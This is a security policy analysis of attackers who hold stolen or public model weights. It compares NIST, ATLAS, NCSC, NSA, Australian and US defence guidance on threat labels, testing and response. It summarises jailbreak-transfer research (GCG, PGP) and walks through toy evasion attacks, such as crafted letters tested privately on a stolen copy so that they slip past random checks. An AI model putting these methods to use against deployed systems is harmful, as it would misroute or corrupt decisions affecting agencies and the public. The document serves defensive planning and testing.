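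PGP was much more successful, and for all eight models it beat GCG even when GCG had the fine-tuned weights. An attacker's choice of method can therefore matter more than whether they have the base weights or the fine-tuned ones. This doesn't make the base weights more useful, since an attacker with the fine-tuned weights could run the better method on those. For each target, PGP also used the four other fine-tuned versions of the same base model. A real attacker would have to make their own versions, which anyone with the base model and some computing power can do.

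*One Leak Away* tested whether models would comply with harmful requests, whereas the agency is worried about misrouted letters. Fine-tuning on programming exercises or sorted letters may barely change a model's tendency to refuse, so a prompt that overcomes refusal in the base model could still work on the fine-tuned one. But the agency's fine-tuning is meant to change how the model sorts letters, so an attack that misroutes a letter in the base model might transfer less well than the paper's jailbreaks did. The models the paper tested were also small by current standards.

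*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) identifies two predictors of whether a jailbreak transfers between models: how strong it is on the model where the attacker prepared it, and how similarly the two models represent the same text internally. A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and tends to keep much of its internal structure. The study also found that training one model on another's harmless answers makes their representations more alike. An attacker who could query the assistant might train their copy of the base model on its harmless answers to make the two more similar.

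Sometimes the base weights are part of the deployed model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. If the vendor had adapted a public model this way, anyone could download most of the numbers that the assistant uses. PGP succeeded 66% to 85% of the time against models adapted with LoRA. However, T0044 requires complete knowledge of a model, and ATLAS has no separate level for an attacker who knows most of it.

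### How an update makes a stolen copy stale

A stolen copy matches the deployed model only until the owner changes it. In the toy urgency flag, whose weights are 2 and −3, adding one advertising word lowered a letter's score from 2 to −1. If the vendor then retrains the flag and the second weight becomes −1.5, the thief's letter scores 0.5 and counts as urgent again.

With two advertising words, the letter would have scored −4 before the update and −1 after it, so the attack would still have worked. An attacker who expects updates can leave a margin like this, but the letter will look stranger.

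After the update, the thief holds a relative of the deployed model and is in much the same position as someone with the base model. Under NIST's evasion wording, they have gone from white-box to gray-box although their own knowledge has not changed. How much they have lost depends on the kind of update, and the experiments by Tan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence:

- The vendor might train the existing weights further. When the researchers put fine-tuned models through another round of training, based on human preferences, PGP's success rate fell by 5 to 13 percentage points but remained between 54% and 76%.
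- The vendor might store the weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. This changed PGP's success rate by no more than 6 points in either direction.
- The vendor might switch to a different base model. Prompts prepared on the wrong base model usually did worse than those prepared on the right one, but many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time. The larger Llama 2 was a poor source, with an average of about 37%.

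These figures probably understate the drop in success rate for an ordinary attack, because PGP searches specifically for prompts that will transfer. GCG does not, and its success rate fell by about half or more on most of the models when it used only the base weights. The experiments also started from base models, so none of them tested a stolen copy of a deployed model against later releases.

There seem to be no published measurements of how quickly a stolen copy becomes less useful for preparing attacks on the deployed model. Researchers could measure this by preparing attacks on one release of a model and testing them on each later release. The result would depend more on the vendor's update schedule than on the time since the theft, because the stolen copy matches the deployed model until the vendor updates it. An agency that freezes a model version for testing and approval therefore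 also keeps a thief's copy exact for that long. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) addresses how owners can protect leaked neural networks against white-box adversarial examples.

Updating a model often to make stolen copies outdated can expose it to poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe the poisoning of Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious software. In all three cases, the attackers relied on the models continuing to learn from new material. If the vendor retrained the assistant on each month's letters, old copies would lose value faster, but anyone who wrote to the agency might be able to influence the next version.

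### What a single label hides

One objection to the three labels is that a single label covers several kinds of knowledge with different consequences. NIST's general section classes both an attacker who holds the base model and one who holds the deployed weights as gray-box, but at least one defence works much better against the first.

Tan and colleagues designed that defence, which they call PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning, the defender uses a secret key to rearrange and rescale the base model's internal numbers without changing its outputs. The fine-tuned model then differs internally from anything an attacker can derive from the public version. In tests on four model families, this reduced PGP's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%. An attacker who guessed ten keys at random reached a success rate of about 30% with the best one.

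The researchers acknowledge that someone with the protected weights could work out an approximate key. A thief would hardly need the key, because they could attack the stolen copy directly. The defence therefore relies on the deployed weights staying secret. An agency that knew only that the defence resisted "gray-box attackers" could easily miss this.

An attacker's label can also stay the same after the attacker learns something important. A thief who has the exact weights and then obtains the system prompt and filters stays in the same class in NIST's general and evasion sections, and already had full model access under ATLAS. Yet the MELON experiment showed that knowing how a defence works can make an attack considerably more successful.

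Researchers apply different labels to the same knowledge. Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows which features a model uses but has to estimate its training data, algorithm and parameters. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses the same four components but calls this attacker black-box. A review, *SoK: The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), requires a white-box attacker to have access to the datasets, weights, hyperparameters, preprocessing and defences. Of the four attackers in the table, only the one with the training data could meet that standard. The review adds that white-box access often applies to open-source systems, which is doubtful if the attacker needs everything on the list.

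### Finer schemes

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge as a tuple, (*D*, *X*, *f*, *w*), for training data, features, algorithm and parameters. This separates some of the attackers that NIST's general section groups together. A thief with the exact weights is (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *w*), where the hat means that the thief has to estimate the training data. Neither of Biggio and Roli's two kinds of limited-knowledge attacker fits this thief, because both have to estimate the parameters.

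An attacker who holds the base model is classified as (*D̂*, *X*, *f*, *ŵ*), and so is one who trained a rough imitation with the same architecture on a few hundred old letters. The base weights could be a much better estimate of the deployed weights, but the notation does not show how good an estimate is.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, divide the black-box class much more finely. They surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by four questions:

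- Can the attacker query the target before the final attempt?
- Does each answer contain only a label, scores for the top few labels, or scores for all of them?
- How closely does the attacker's own data resemble the training data?
- Does the attacker have enough of that data to train a useful model?

They also noted whether each attack used a ready-made pretrained model. Their table has 24 combinations, and they found no published attack for 12 of them. The neglected combinations include an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the training data, which they think may be the most realistic case.

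The finer scheme helped Suya and colleagues find unfair comparisons, in which some papers claimed that a new attack beat an older one that had been given fewer resources. In one case, they improved the older attack by letting it use surrogate models, and the paper's claim no longer held. They also built an attack that uses the score of the top label. It beat the existing attack of that kind but mostly lost to one that used only labels, so extra information does not help an attacker who lacks a good method for using it.

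Because this scheme covers only black-box attacks, it has no level for someone with the exact weights. The closest case is a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker can query the model without limit but cannot read its weights. Under NIST's definitions, this would be a black-box attacker, even though the attacker has the unlimited private trials that seem to be the main benefit of stealing a language model.

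Tan and colleagues use a newer scheme that records an attacker's access to the target separately from their access to the model the target came from. It includes a "no-box" level for an attacker who gets no feedback from the target. If the company holds the base model and can only post letters to the agency, it has no-box access to the assistant and white-box access to the base model. These two labels describe the company's position better than "gray-box" does, although they leave out the prompt and filters.

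### The case for three labels

The white-box label is useful as a worst case because testers who assume full knowledge don't have to guess what a thief took. After a break-in, the agency may never find out whether the intruder copied the filters along with the weights, so it is safer to assume they did.

Describing an attacker's knowledge in finer detail also produces more cases than any agency will test. The assistant has at least seven parts that an attacker might know: the architecture, weights, training data, system prompt, filters, retrieval data and tools. If each is either known or unknown, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, before counting partial knowledge or different kinds of query access. Three labels are also easier to use in a contract or briefing, where many readers will not know what a feature representation is.

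An agency could keep the labels, count anyone with the deployed weights as a white-box attacker whether or not they have the training data, and then list what else the attacker knows and can do. For example, a test plan might specify "white-box on the deployed weights, no knowledge of the prompt or filters, can send letters but sees no output". The plan should also state which version of the model the attacker copied, because the same attacker may be much less dangerous after an update.

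## What civilian and allied government guidance tells deployers to assume

An agency planning for a thief who has its assistant's weights would probably start with the advice that governments publish for organisations running AI systems, rather than with NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and their counterparts in allied countries write most of this advice together, and much of it is voluntary.

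Four documents bear most closely on the question:

- The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component. The NCSC first published them in 2022 and, as DataGuidance reported, updated them in May 2024.
- The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) are a joint work with CISA and 21 other agencies, from 18 countries in all.
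- The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with six partner agencies, is for organisations that run a system somebody else developed.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued guidance on AI supply chains with agencies from seven other countries, and updated it in March 2026.

The comparison leaves out guidance specifically on AI agents and rules that bind one government's own agencies, such as memoranda from the US Office of Management and Budget. It therefore covers what the bodies compared here advise, which may differ from what a particular agency has to do.

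| Guidance | Does it name attackers by what they know? | What does it use NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS for? | Does it treat weights as an asset? | Does it give advice for weights that are already stolen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC principles | yes, from "open box" to "closed box" (3.1) | both as background on threats (1.1) and for red teaming (1.4); ATLAS also for deciding what to publish (1.3) | yes (2.2, 3.1) | no; general incident handling (4.3) |
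| NCSC guidelines | no | ATLAS in a note and as further reading; a 2019 NIST draft as further reading | yes (sections 2 and 3) | no; general incident plans (section 3) |
| NSA and partners | no | ATLAS for assessing threats; NIST's taxonomy not cited | yes ("Protect model weights") | no; containment and rollback |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | no | both, to label risks | mainly as something to tamper with or hide malware in | no; supplier incident plans |

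None of the four includes advice written for deployers whose model weights an adversary already has, though each includes some advice they could use.

### The open-box attacker in the UK principles

In principle 3.1, the NCSC places attackers on a scale by how much they know. An "open box" attacker has complete information about the model's architecture, weights and biases (the constants the model adds). A "closed box" attacker has no prior knowledge but can query the model and see its decision.

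The NCSC's definition of an open-box attacker is clearer about stolen weights than NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker. It includes the weights and does not require the training data, so a thief who copied the deployed weights and architecture is an open-box attacker. The NCSC also describes attacker knowledge as a scale, so an attacker can get closer to open-box by learning more, for example by finding out how a system prepares its inputs. An attacker with only the base model would fall somewhere in between, but the scale has no units, so two testers could disagree about where.

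Most of the advice in 3.1 is about keeping attackers from gaining detailed knowledge of the model. The model should return only what the user needs. Engineers may see more detail than ordinary users, and people who need raw values but are not fully trusted might get them at lower precision or less often. In 3.2, the NCSC suggests limiting the query rate to make a "closed box attack" harder to develop.

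Suppose the urgency flag outputs a probability of 0.7312, and the agency shows only the word "urgent". An outsider can no longer estimate the gradient from small changes in that number, but a thief with the weights can still see the full probability by running the stolen copy.

The NCSC defines the open-box attacker in 3.1 but gives no measures there for dealing with one. Some useful measures appear earlier, in principle 1.2, where the NCSC tells organisations to work out how a model failure would affect the wider system and to consider adding rules outside the model. It doesn't connect this advice to the scale, so a reader who had carried out everything in 3.1 and 3.2 could easily believe they had dealt with attackers across the whole scale.

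### Hiding the base model

The NCSC's Principle 1.3, "Minimise an adversary's knowledge", comes closest to describing an attacker who practises on a copy. The NCSC warns that an organisation known to be fine-tuning an open-source model may be more vulnerable to attacks developed on a surrogate model with the same parent. The same applies to a service known to run on a variant of a particular open language model. Under Principle 2.4, the NCSC adds that a deployer who buys in a pre-trained model may be vulnerable to attacks designed for the base model.

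The NCSC recommends reviewing information before releasing it, including marketing material, privacy policies and academic papers. The review should compare this material with cases in ATLAS where attackers worked from public information. One such case involves an email security product that put its model's scores in message headers. The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) already had a section on this under the same heading.

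The experiments by Tan and colleagues support the warning, but they also suggest that keeping the base model secret gives limited protection, at least against jailbreaks of this kind. Many prompts prepared on the wrong base model still worked.

Public bodies may also struggle to keep such a secret. A contract notice can name the vendor, and people affected by an automated decision may be entitled to ask how the agency reached it. The NCSC acknowledges that details of many models in use may already be public.

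Kerckhoffs's principle allows this kind of secrecy, but it suggests also checking whether the system would still be acceptable if everything about the model became known. The NCSC asks organisations to weigh the benefits of each release against its risks, which assumes that the organisation controls the release, as it no longer does after a theft.

### Why the agencies want weights protected

The NSA and its partners give the most detailed advice on keeping weights safe. They recommend encrypting the weights and storing the keys in a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device. The weights should be kept in a vault or an isolated part of the network. Only a few privileged users should have access, under two-person control so that nobody can reach the weights alone. Deployers should also disable hardware connections they don't need and guard against side channels, through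 which a machine's electrical or radio emissions can reveal what it is processing.

They explain in their conclusion that weights are the product of expensive computing power, training data and improvements in algorithms. The NCSC similarly describes an organisation's digital assets in principle 2.2 as a large investment that attracts thieves. Both arguments resemble MITRE's early concern with theft as a loss of intellectual property.

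The 2023 guidelines give two other reasons. In section 3, the NCSC and its partners warn that someone who acquires the weights may be able to reconstruct what the model does or the data it was trained on. In section 2, they tell organisations to understand the value of their models, prompts, logs and assessments, including "where access to them enables an attacker". That phrase is the closest any of the four documents comes to treating theft as preparation for a further attack. The assessments include records of a model's unsafe capabilities and failure modes, so a thief who finds the vendor's last red-team report may not need to compute an attack.

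An organisation's reason for protecting weights affects what it does after a theft. If it protects them only because they were expensive, it will investigate how the file got out, since the damage is largely done once somebody copies them. An organisation concerned that the weights help an attacker will also consider whether to keep using the model, because that danger lasts as long as the model stays in service.

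Suppose an agency downloads an open model, runs it unchanged on its own servers, and follows the NSA's advice to keep the weights in a vault under two-person control. The vault is worth having because it makes the file harder for an intruder to alter, but it cannot keep the weights secret when anyone can download them. The agency therefore faces an open-box attacker from its first day of operation.

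British guidance for public bodies separates theft from its later use in another way. The UK government has a voluntary Code of Practice for AI cyber security, which it also intended as the basis for a standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. It commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect, to write a guide to following the Code. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* lists model theft with model extraction and inversion as privacy attacks, and groups evasion separately with poisoning and supply-chain attacks. Someone who assessed the groups one at a time might treat theft as a breach of confidentiality and miss that it makes evasion easier. The guide's glossary defines evasion and extraction but not white-box, gray-box or black-box attackers.

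The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), also a joint publication, covers a different asset, the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarises its three main risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, which is a gradual change in the data a system receives. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies to review the guidance. An agency that did so would be better prepared for poisoning, which starts with the data, but an attacker who has stolen the weights doesn't need to tamper with the data.

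### Theft, a breach and a known model

Guidance for deployers on expecting an intruder overlaps with guidance on planning for stolen weights, but the two start from different assumptions. Both also differ from guidance on preventing the theft.

| | Preventing theft | Assuming a breach | Assuming a known model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the deployer | How do we keep the weights from leaving? | What if an intruder is already in our network? | What if someone can practise on an exact copy of our model? |
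| Typical measures | encryption, isolated storage, two-person control | monitoring, separate network zones, containment | limits on what the system can do, checks outside the model, tests by people who have the weights |
| Value once a copy is out | protects the next model | helps to stop further intrusions | still protects the system in use |

The second assumption is common in modern security. The NSA and its partners recommend zero trust, an approach in which a network verifies every request, including those from inside. They describe it as a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". Deployers should therefore be able to detect an intruder quickly and limit the damage. In the 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners likewise want incident plans to reflect that security incidents are inevitable.

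An agency can respond well by the standards of zero trust and still be left exposed. Suppose an intruder gets into the server that runs the document assistant and copies the weights. The security team notices the next morning, blocks the account, and disconnects the server. It checks the installed model against its recorded checksum, and they match, so nobody has tampered with the model. The team then closes the gap the intruder used and puts the assistant back into service.

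Three months later, a letter arrives in the post. The sender has tested its wording on the stolen copy, and that wording will make the assistant send the letter to the wrong office. Zero trust offers little help here because it controls who can reach a system and what they may do. A member of the public is allowed to write to the agency, and the letter gives the sender no access to the network.

Conversely, an attacker can know the model without breaching the agency's network, because the vendor published the weights, an employee of the vendor leaked them, or somebody broke into the vendor's systems. *Hacking AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related point that some attacks on machine learning need little or no access to the victim's system or network. An intruder can also seriously breach the agency, reading thousands of case files, and learn nothing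 about the weights because the model runs on the vendor's machines.

So an agency that assumes breach has not necessarily planned for an attacker who knows the model. It also needs to ask what an intruder might have taken, and whether that would still be useful once the intruder is gone, as stolen weights would be.

Three of the four documents recommend rollback in some form. The NSA and its partners advise deployers to prepare to return quickly to the "last known good state" if an update causes trouble or someone compromises the system. This is sensible advice against tampering, but it can put a stolen model back into use. Suppose a thief copied version 4 of the assistant's model in March, and the vendor replaced it with version 5 in June. If version 5 develops a fault in July and the agency restores version 4, the thief's copy will again match the model in use. The checksum would confirm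 that version 4 was intact, but it can't detect that someone had copied it.

A deployer could deal with this by recording which versions may have leaked and testing them again before restoring them. In principle 2.3, the NCSC recommends keeping metadata for each model, including its creator, limitations and secure hash, and a deployer could easily add suspected leaks to it.

In principle 4.1, the NCSC says that continual learning, in which a model keeps training on material it receives in use, can create a "moving target" for attackers. This is the only advice in the four documents that would make a stolen copy less accurate, though the NCSC does not present it as a response to theft. The NCSC also warns that continual learning lets untrusted people influence the model, the same trade-off that arose with monthly retraining on the public's letters.

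### What the agencies use NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS for

All four documents refer to ATLAS, and three refer to NIST's work on attacks. Most of these references point to lists of threats elsewhere. None of the documents uses NIST's three knowledge labels to specify an attacker a deployer should be able to withstand.

In the principles, the NCSC recommends the 2023 edition of NIST AI 100-2 to technical staff and calls it, along with ATLAS and other sources, a good foundation for thinking about vulnerabilities. That edition's general definition of a white-box attacker does not match the open-box attacker in principle 3.1, and the NCSC does not discuss the difference.

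The reference in the 2023 guidelines is weaker. Their further reading includes NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy, which NIST had already withdrawn, and the description printed under it belongs to another item on the list, a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. The NCSC and its partners had accidentally pointed readers to the only NIST text whose main definition of a white-box attacker explicitly included the model's parameters.

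The NSA and its partners cite ATLAS where they tell deployers to assess and document the threats that apply to them. A deployer that worked through the ATLAS matrix would have to decide whether the Full AI Model Access technique applied. That decision could prompt it to plan for an attacker who already has this access, but not if it reads the technique only as something to prevent.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the NIST taxonomy most systematically. They attach NIST's attack identifiers to the risks they describe and pair each risk with a question for the deployer or its supplier. They list five identifiers for data poisoning. For evasion, they list NISTAML.022 and NISTAML.025 and ask how the organisation designs a model "to be resilient to unusual inputs".

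The second number is for black-box evasion. NIST has no number for white-box evasion, so the Australian agency and its partners could not have listed one. The first number is a general entry that includes attackers who have the weights but doesn't name them. The guidance, which eight governments endorsed, therefore has the same gap as NIST's numbering. An organisation that built a test plan from these numbers could run only a black-box test and believe it had covered both.

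The Australian guidance describes attackers who change their methods in response to new controls, which is part of what NIST means by an adaptive attack. But the passage is about simple rule-based filters and does not mention attackers who can study the model.

The NCSC has also published a paper on attacks against machine learning. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*, the paper sorts attacks into seven classes, such as model characterisation and model input manipulation, and relates them to eight goals, including reconnaissance and evading detection. Learning about a model is therefore part of an attack, much as it is in ATLAS. This classification is quite useful in planning for stolen weights, provided that the planner considers how an attacker could use what they learn in one class of attack in the next.

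### When the vendor holds the weights

Much of the advice on protecting weights assumes that the deployer has a copy of them. The NSA and its partners write mainly for organisations that run externally developed systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, and they exclude organisations that only use a system someone else has deployed. The section on protecting weights therefore does not apply directly to an agency that reaches its model over the internet, and such an agency could not carry out most of the advice.

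This is probably a common position for small public bodies. The UK implementation guide includes the example of a local council that uses a language model through an outside provider's interface to build a chatbot for advising on and handling planning applications. A thief who wanted the model's weights would attack the provider, so the council might have excellent security and still face an attacker with a perfect copy of the model.

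The 2023 guidelines fit this case better. They are for "providers", including public authorities that have an AI system developed and put it into service under their own name. The NCSC and its partners recognise that organisations using someone else's AI component often can't see enough of it to judge the risks. They want the component's supplier to take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain and to tell those users about any remaining risks.

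It is unclear whether this would include news of a theft. A vendor could reasonably regard a stolen copy of its model as a remaining risk that its customers should know about, but it could also regard the theft as a loss of its own property, particularly if no customer data had leaked. The guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners is more useful on this point because it tells organisations to make sure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them, and to put security requirements into contracts. An agency could use that advice to write a clause requiring the vendor to report any known or suspected copying of the weights, with the version and the likely date.

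The NSA and its partners tell deployers to require a threat model from the system's primary developer and to use it when assessing threats and planning mitigations. An agency deploying the system could ask whether that threat model includes an adversary who has the deployed weights and, if so, how the vendor tested for one. If the vendor left this adversary out, the agency at least knows it must ask the vendor to model and test for one or do without that work.

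Once the agency hears of a theft, it still has to decide what to do. Section 2 of the 2023 guidelines advises organisations to be ready to switch mission-critical systems to an alternative if a supplier's component does not meet their security criteria. This advice was not written for stolen weights, but it could help. If the agency treated exposure of the weights as a failure of those criteria, it would have a replacement model ready and already tested on its own letters. Otherwise, it might have to choose between continuing with a model that an adversary can study and sorting everything by hand.

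The existing guidance may be general on purpose, which would be a fair reason not to require every deployer to plan for an attacker with stolen weights. Three of the four documents tell readers to consider the advice alongside their own "threat profile", and in the guidelines the NCSC and its partners say that incident plans should reflect different scenarios. A careful deployer with a serious adversary could add stolen weights to its scenarios, and one that only uses AI to sort parking complaints could reasonably leave them out. But generality is a less convincing reason not to mention such an attacker at all, since the organisations that rely most on general guidance are likely to lack specialists who would think of it themselves.

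### Treating the output as untrusted

A stronger defence is that a deployer need not consider what the attacker knows if the surrounding system is safe whatever the model produces. It then doesn't matter whether the attacker used gradients or guessed.

Several passages support designs of this kind. In section 1 of the guidelines, the NCSC and its partners tell organisations to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger, using fail-safes outside the model if necessary. In the principles, the NCSC says that measures against prompt injection cannot eliminate it and advises limiting a chat assistant's access to sensitive data. It also recommends layered checks that include ordinary if-then rules.

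Limiting the assistant's permissions works very well against many harmful actions, such as forwarding a personnel file. The limits also protect against ordinary mistakes, and the agency can test them without having the weights or hiring anyone who understands gradients. A deployer with a small budget should probably set these limits before doing anything else in the guidance.

The defence is weaker when the output is itself the decision. When the assistant marks a letter "not urgent", it is acting within its permissions. Both "urgent" and "not urgent" are acceptable outputs, so a fixed rule about outputs cannot determine which is right for a particular letter. Somebody has to read the letter, which is the work the agency bought the assistant to avoid. Spam filters and intrusion detectors, which the Australian guidance gives as targets of evasion, have the same problem. The harm comes from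 something they let through, so there may be no action for anyone to approve.

Deployers can still watch for mistakes. In principle 1.2, the NCSC asks them to consider what would happen if the model's error rate spiked, and how they would notice. This works well for a broad failure, such as a faulty update, but not for a thief who targets one particular letter, because that would not cause a spike.

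Suppose the assistant sorts 5,000 letters a week and normally misroutes 2% of them, or 100. If the errors are independent, that total will usually vary by about 10 either way by chance. One crafted letter raises it from 100 to 101, and the error rate from 2% to 2.02%, which nobody watching the rate would notice.

Random checks do a little better. If clerks reread 5% of letters, chosen at random, the crafted letter has a 5% chance of being among them. These checks hinder an attacker without the model's weights much more than one who has stolen them. Someone without the weights who had to practise on the live system, and could somehow see the results, might send 60 trial letters. The clerks would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of rereading at least one, and might recognise it as odd. The thief can practise in private and send only the final letter, which has a 95% chance of going unread.

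Advice to distrust the output therefore protects against a white-box attacker only if a person or another system can check the output independently. A second model might provide that check, but it could share the first one's weaknesses, and if it is public, the thief can practise attacks on both together. A person who reads only the assistant's summary can't check independently, because the summary comes from the first model and the letter it summarizes may have been written to manipulate that model.

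The agency could instead choose its checks by how much harm a mistake would do. It might send every letter that mentions a court date or a medical emergency to a clerk, whatever label the assistant gives it. The NCSC recommends this kind of simple rule outside the model, and a thief could not learn it from the stolen weights. If the thief learned of the rule some other way, they would have to omit or disguise the court date, which might defeat the purpose of the letter. However, clerks would have to read more letters, and the rule would not catch mistakes the agency had not thought of.

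To learn whether such a rule works, the agency would have to test the whole system against someone who knows the model. The NSA and its partners recommend having outside experts do penetration testing before deployment, and doing adversarial testing after any change to the model. They do not specify what the testers should know, so an agency could follow this advice whether its testers have the weights or only a login.

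## Defence requirements and the record of what agencies test

A defence department can lose a model's weights in ways that most agencies can't. A foreign intelligence service may break into a contractor's servers, or an army may recover the weights from a drone it has shot down. Four American texts bear most directly on how the US Department of Defense, which now also uses the name Department of War, prepares for an adversary who has them:

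- The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) is advice on securing any AI system the department operates. The advice itself is not binding, but it rests on instructions that are. Under one of them, every system needs an official's authorisation before it begins operating.
- The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets mandatory procedures for two kinds of test. Operational tests check whether a system does its job in realistic conditions, and live-fire tests check how well it survives attack and how lethal it is.
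- The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), ordered a department-wide policy on AI security. The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual law that sets US defence policy.
- The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), ordered a framework of security requirements for AI, which the department must impose on its contractors.

This comparison does not cover British or NATO requirements, which may differ. The rules for systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence may also differ, since the tailoring guide refers owners of those systems to separate policies.

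| Text | Attacker knowledge that testers should assume | Use of NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS | Response to loss of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, tailoring guide | none specified | relies heavily on ATLAS; does not cite NIST's taxonomy | none specified; a change in risk posture should lead to a new authorisation |
| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 | none specified | cites neither | none specified; each programme sets its own triggers for retesting |
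| US Congress, Section 1512 | none specified | requires "industry-recognized frameworks" but names none | none specified |
| US Congress, Section 1513 | none specified | names neither; points to another series of NIST publications | incident reporting procedures, but no duty to retest or withdraw |

### Full model access in the tailoring guide

In an appendix to the tailoring guide, the Department of Defense lists threats to AI systems at each stage of their life, many of them taken from ATLAS, and pairs them with recommended measures. The list for deployed systems has 23 entries, including "Full Model Access", "Train Proxy Model", "Evade Model" and "Verify Attack". An official who worked through the list would therefore come across most of the steps a thief might take.

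The department's answer to all 23 is that organisations must secure the environment in which the system runs, using measures such as configuration control, encryption, contingency planning and monitoring. For full model access, this advice is mostly about prevention. A thief who verifies an attack on a stolen copy does so outside that environment, where the department's monitoring cannot detect it.

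The guide also recommends numbered security controls, with separate columns for the AI model and the infrastructure that hosts it. The controls for development include threat modelling for the model and penetration testing for both. Neither appears in the list for deployed systems. Other rules may still require them, but a team working only from these lists would have no prompt to repeat its threat modelling after a theft. The list for deployed systems does include contingency plans, but only for the infrastructure. A plan written for server failure may not cover a case where the model still works but an adversary has a copy.

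The guide cites NIST AI 100-1, a general framework for managing AI risk, but not AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks. It does not use the labels white-box, gray-box and black-box. Department of Defense staff are likely to meet "black box" in another sense. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term for software or AI components that lead to unknown performance in untested situations. A component can be a black box to its testers in this sense even if an adversary has all its weights.

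The tailoring guide was still in use in July 2026, when the DoD's chief information officer listed it in an online library.

### What a live-fire test has to include

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, because the Department of Defense considered test procedures for them too immature. The manual would therefore cover a military version of the urgency flag but not a language model that reads and summarises letters.

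For systems in scope, live-fire tests must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, extraction and other techniques against AI. This is stronger than the civilian advice to do adversarial testing, because it names the attacks and makes them mandatory. But it does not specify what the attackers should know. The manual's definition of evasion covers any deliberate attempt to deceive an AI system, so a team could meet the requirement by using the model's exact gradients or by painting an object without any knowledge of the model.

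The manual's definition of extraction is odder, because it describes a use of AI rather than an attack on it. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information or features from data "using AI techniques", whereas in NIST's taxonomy model extraction is an attack carried out through queries. The context makes clear that testers should treat extraction as an attack, but they will have to decide for themselves whether it means copying the model.

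Manual 5000.101 does not specify an attacker who has the weights, but other documents could. Live-fire testers also have to follow two other manuals, one of them on realistic testing of survivability, and a particular programme may have a classified assessment of its adversaries.

Much of the manual concerns test data. Developers and testers share one test dataset, and testers keep a second, independent one that developers never see, which should represent real operations and include unfamiliar examples. This is a good test of whether a model has merely learned its developers' examples, but it doesn't measure resistance to attack. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of the vehicles in an independent dataset of drone images, and an adversary with the weights then designs a camouflage pattern that hides a vehicle from it. The 95% figure remains correct for ordinary vehicles, but the department can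 learn almost nothing from it about how well the classifier detects vehicles with the pattern.

### Testers who hold the weights

Many civilian agencies would struggle to give testers the weights of a vendor's model. The Department of Defense requires its test organisations to work with a programme's manager on contract terms that give testers access to the developer's training data, hyperparameters and models, including "architectures and trained parameters". The manager must also give the test team access to the trained models and datasets needed to evaluate performance.

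A team that obtained all this would have everything in NIST's general definition of a white-box attacker, plus the weights. It could compute gradients, design the camouflage pattern and test it on the real system.

However, the manual says this access is for checking the developer's claims about performance. Unless someone asks for a stolen-weights test, a team could use the weights only to rerun the developer's accuracy tests, then run its evasion tests with ordinary inputs, as an outsider would.

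The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government teams that test systems during development, uses "visibility" to mean access to information about how a model reaches its decisions. Testers use this access to learn which features of an input drive the output and when the model is likely to fail. Attackers want the same information, so the department needs to protect a test team's list of failure cases as carefully as the model's weights.

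### Tests that do not depend on the attacker's knowledge

The same guidebook describes formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has some property. These matter for stolen weights because a proof can cover every input of a certain kind, including the one a fully informed attacker would choose.

The three-feature classifier from earlier shows how this works. With weights of (2, −1, 0.5) and a bias of −0.5, it gives the input (1, 1, 2) a score of 2 − 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and it flags anything above zero. If an attacker can change each feature by at most ε, the lowest score they can reach is

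1.5 − ε(2 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5 − 3.5ε

With ε at 0.5, this is −0.25, which matches the successful attack worked out earlier. With ε at 0.4, it is 0.1, so the classifier will flag the input whatever the attacker does within that limit. Knowing the weights does not help the attacker, because the calculation already assumes the attacker's best possible choice.

Neural networks need more elaborate methods. One is to express the question as a set of constraints and check whether any permitted input leads to a hazardous output. If the software proves that no such input exists, the network is safe in that respect. The Department of Defense reports that a tool called Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, which it notes is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and many models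 round them fairly coarsely.

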